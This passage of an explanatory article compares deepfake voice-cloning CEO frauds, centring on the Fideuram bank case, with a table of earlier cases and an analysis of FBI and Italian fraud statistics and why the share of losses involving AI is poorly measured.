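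The call came after the payment but in time to recover the money. Reuters' *Italian businessman loses €1m to scammers using AI-generated voice* (2025) reported that the money was frozen within about a week of Crosetto's statement, and ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) placed it in a Dutch bank account. Moratti later got it back. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reported that the fraudsters had asked him for another million. Milan prosecutors, whose office also handles the Fideuram case, put two foreign citizens under investigation.

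### The cases side by side

| Date | Victim | Sent | Recovered | Person imitated | Channel | Person deceived | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | British energy company | €220,000 | Unreported, but insurer paid | Parent company's chief executive | Phone | Company's chief executive | Foreign number, missing refund |
| January 2020 | Japanese company's Hong Kong branch | $35m (about €31.5m) | Unreported | Director by voice, lawyer by email | Phone, email | Branch manager | Unreported |
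| January 2024 | Arup | $25.6m (about €23.5m) | None reported | Finance chief and colleagues | Message, video call | Employee | Check with head office |
| Reported May 2024 | WPP | Nothing | Not applicable | Chief executive in writing, another executive by voice | WhatsApp, video call | Nobody | Target didn't comply |
| July 2024 | Ferrari | Nothing | Not applicable | Chief executive | WhatsApp, phone | Nobody | Question about a book |
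| February 2025 | Massimo Moratti | Nearly €1m | All | Defence minister | Phone | Moratti | Probably his call to the real minister |
| March 2025 | Multinational in Singapore | $499,000 (about €460,000) | Almost all, at least frozen | Finance chief and others | WhatsApp, video call | Finance director | Reportedly a bank's suspicion |
| February 2026 | Fideuram | €95.18m | €42.6m returned, €13.1m frozen | Intesa's chief executive in writing, lawyer by voice | WhatsApp, phone, email | Chairman, head of treasury | Portuguese bank's warning |

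The victims who paid discovered the fraud when they noticed a phone number or a missing refund, reached the real person or head office, or heard from a bank. None is reported to have detected it by listening. At Ferrari, the voice made the executive suspicious, but the executive still had to ask a question to be sure. This fits the listening experiments and supports using checks that don't depend on how a voice sounds.

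Several victims had another chance to notice the fraud when the fraudsters asked for more money. The British executive became suspicious at the second request, as HSBC reportedly did in Singapore, and Moratti's fraudsters also asked for more. Fideuram made 11 payments without anyone there stopping the series, and Arup made 15. In both cases the victims probably saw the payments as parts of one deal they had already accepted, so each transfer didn't feel like a new decision.

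The speed of the response explains better than the size of the fraud why some cases in the table were easier to reverse. The police in Singapore had the money within days, while Arup's employee took longer to raise the alarm.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers a much larger set of cases, from the United States. It describes a team that contacts banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 the team acted in 3,900 incidents, in which criminals had tried to steal $1.16 billion, and froze 58% of that sum. The money returned to Fideuram or frozen also comes to 58% of what the bank sent, so it did about as well as an average victim whose case reached the FBI's team. That is a fairly high standard, because the team can only help people who report quickly enough for a freeze to be worth trying.

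In one of the FBI's examples, the receiving bank stopped a fraud, as Banco BPI did with its warning. In April 2025 a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to an account that had received stolen money a month earlier. The receiving bank knew about the earlier fraud and asked the sender's bank to confirm the payment details, which turned out to be false. The sender's bank then recalled the money.

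### What is unusual about Fideuram?

None of the earlier victims in the table was a bank. Besides the confusion over the 2020 case, Il Post mistakenly describes Arup, the victim of the 2024 video call, as an important Hong Kong financial institution. News reports had called the Arup employee a "finance worker", which is easy to misread. Banca Ifis may be a second bank targeted with a cloned voice, but the evidence of cloning is weak.

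A bank is harder to defraud in some ways, since its staff handle payments for a living and have rules for them. But it also keeps more cash ready to send than most companies. Fideuram was better placed than most victims to recover the money, because it could contact the receiving banks as a fellow bank.

Like Molesini, the victim in 2019 headed a subsidiary and believed he was helping the head of the parent company. But Molesini had to persuade someone else to pay, while the other victims could send the money themselves or order the transfer as part of their jobs.

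The most interesting difference is that the Fideuram fraudsters reportedly cloned the lawyer's voice and impersonated the boss in writing. In the 2020 case, the fraudsters cloned the boss's voice and wrote as the lawyer. The WPP attempt also combined written messages from a fake boss with another person's cloned voice, but both of the people impersonated worked for the group. The lawyer at Fideuram supposedly came from a separate firm, which made him look like an independent witness.

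The fraudsters may also have had a practical reason not to clone Messina's voice. Molesini had known him for years and probably knew his voice well, so a clone would have had to fool an old colleague in conversation, which the clone of Vigna failed to do at Ferrari. A lawyer could keep the call short and talk only about the deal. However, no report explains the fraudsters' choice, and Il Fatto Quotidiano reports that they did clone Messina, which would make the case much more like the earlier ones.

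### Is it the largest case of its kind?

Fideuram sent €95.18 million, the most in any publicly known case of this kind. Five of the earlier victims in the table paid, sending a total of about €57 million at the exchange rates of the time.

It is less clear whether Fideuram lost the most money. By the decree's figures it is missing €39.5 million, about a quarter more than the Japanese company sent in 2020, but euro-area prices have also risen by roughly a quarter since then. If the Japanese company recovered nothing, the two losses are almost equal in today's money, and Fideuram's would be slightly smaller on the newspapers' figure of €36 million. If Fideuram never recovers the €13.1 million frozen in Portugal, its loss rises to about €52.6 million and is clearly the largest.

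These comparisons cover only frauds in which a cloned voice or face persuaded a single victim to send money. Other crimes involving deepfakes have larger totals:

- In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance and investment scam that had used deepfakes to take about $46 million, or €42 million, from many victims.
- The 311 Institute mentions a $76 million heist in China. This is most likely a Shanghai case in which two people used manipulated photographs to fool a facial-recognition system and issue false tax invoices. The $76 million was the face value of the invoices, and no employee was tricked into sending that sum.
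- North Korean hackers have used deepfaked video calls to get malicious software onto the computers of people who work in cryptocurrency. The fake face helps them break in, and any theft comes later.

The Fideuram case isn't the largest CEO fraud either, since the Belgian bank Crelan lost more in a case with no known voice clone. If the false lawyer turns out to have been a human mimic, the Fideuram case doesn't belong in this comparison.

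A larger case may also have stayed secret. The 2020 fraud became public 21 months after it happened, only because a little of the money had passed through the United States, and the company's name still isn't public. Months passed before anyone named Arup as the victim of the Hong Kong fraud, and Fideuram kept quiet until a newspaper found out.

### How common are these frauds?

The most detailed figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. Its closest category to CEO fraud is business email compromise, in which criminals break into or imitate an email account to redirect a payment. This category is broader than CEO fraud because it also includes criminals who pose as suppliers or who send home buyers forged instructions from a supposed lawyer.

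| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| Any crime, with a mention of AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Business email compromise, with a mention of AI | 135 | $30.3 million |

Reported losses from business email compromise were 10% higher in 2025 than in 2024, but only 3% higher than in 2023. Voice cloning became cheaper and better between 2023 and 2025, so this small rise is some evidence against a sudden wave of successful AI frauds on companies. The evidence is weak because companies and banks may also have improved their defences.

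In the American figures, only about one in 183 complaints of business email compromise mentioned AI, and those complaints accounted for 1% of the losses. Fideuram's €95 million, which Reuters converts to $108 million, is more than three times the combined losses of the 135 complainants who mentioned AI. A single case of that size would greatly increase the American total, so a large rise or fall from one year to the next may have little to do with how common such frauds are.

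Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, so most of the money was not lost to false bosses. Scammers also target families. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) describes the case of Sharon Brightwell, an American woman who received a call showing her daughter's number and heard what seemed to be her daughter's voice in distress. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to AI-linked "distress" scams in 2025, according to the FBI.

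Italian figures are less detailed. Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram le frodi digitali in crescita del 76%* (2026) reproduces the opening of a Corriere article that cites FABI, a bank employees' union. FABI calculated that the value of digital fraud had risen by 76%, from €152 million to €269 million, using data from Italy's postal police, who investigate online crime. The passage gives no years for the two sums.

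The 76% rise FABI reported is in the amount of money, not the number of victims. The figure covers all digital fraud and doesn't show how much of it involved AI. One case can also change totals this small a lot. If the police had counted Fideuram's €95 million in the later period, it would account for about four fifths of the rise, though nothing in the article suggests that they did.

The same Corriere article cites a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, an American body for people who manage companies' money. In 2025, 74% of companies said frauds of this type had targeted them, up from 63% in 2024. These figures include failed attempts, so a company that deleted one suspicious email may count the same as one that lost millions. They probably cover all kinds of business email compromise.

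European authorities publish little that would help compare this case with earlier ones. Europol's reports on cybercrime describe the use of voice cloning but don't count the cases. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put fraudulent payments across the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024. Banks must report whether a fraudster made a payment or tricked the customer into making it, but not whether the fraudster used AI. The Bank of Italy collects the Italian figures in the same way.

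### Why is the share involving AI so poorly known?

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when the information in it refers to AI. The count therefore excludes companies that were deceived by a cloned voice and never suspected it, and the most convincing clones are the least likely to be included. The FBI notes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

The label can also lead to overcounting. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading program" might mention AI even if the fraudsters used none. Other victims may blame AI because it is less embarrassing than admitting that an ordinary impostor fooled them. The 135 complaints also don't all involve voices, since the FBI's label covers emails written by chatbots too.

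Investigators could correct some of these errors, but they often have no recording to examine and no need to prove that a voice was artificial. Companies that sell voice detectors have more reason to look for AI, but they also benefit if the problem seems large.

There is little data from which to estimate the true total. The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the group seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by a single factor. That adjusts for victims who never complain, but not for those who complained without knowing that the voice was fake.

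If only one in ten victims of AI-assisted business email compromise mentioned AI to the FBI, the true number would be 1,350 complaints, or about 5% of the category. For AI to be involved in half of the category's complaints, only one in 92 of those victims could have mentioned it. Such a low rate is quite possible for emails, because a well-written message gives no sign of who or what wrote it. It is less plausible for cloned voices, because a company that has lost money usually asks the real executive about the call. If the executive denied making it, many victims who had recognised the voice would suspect AI.
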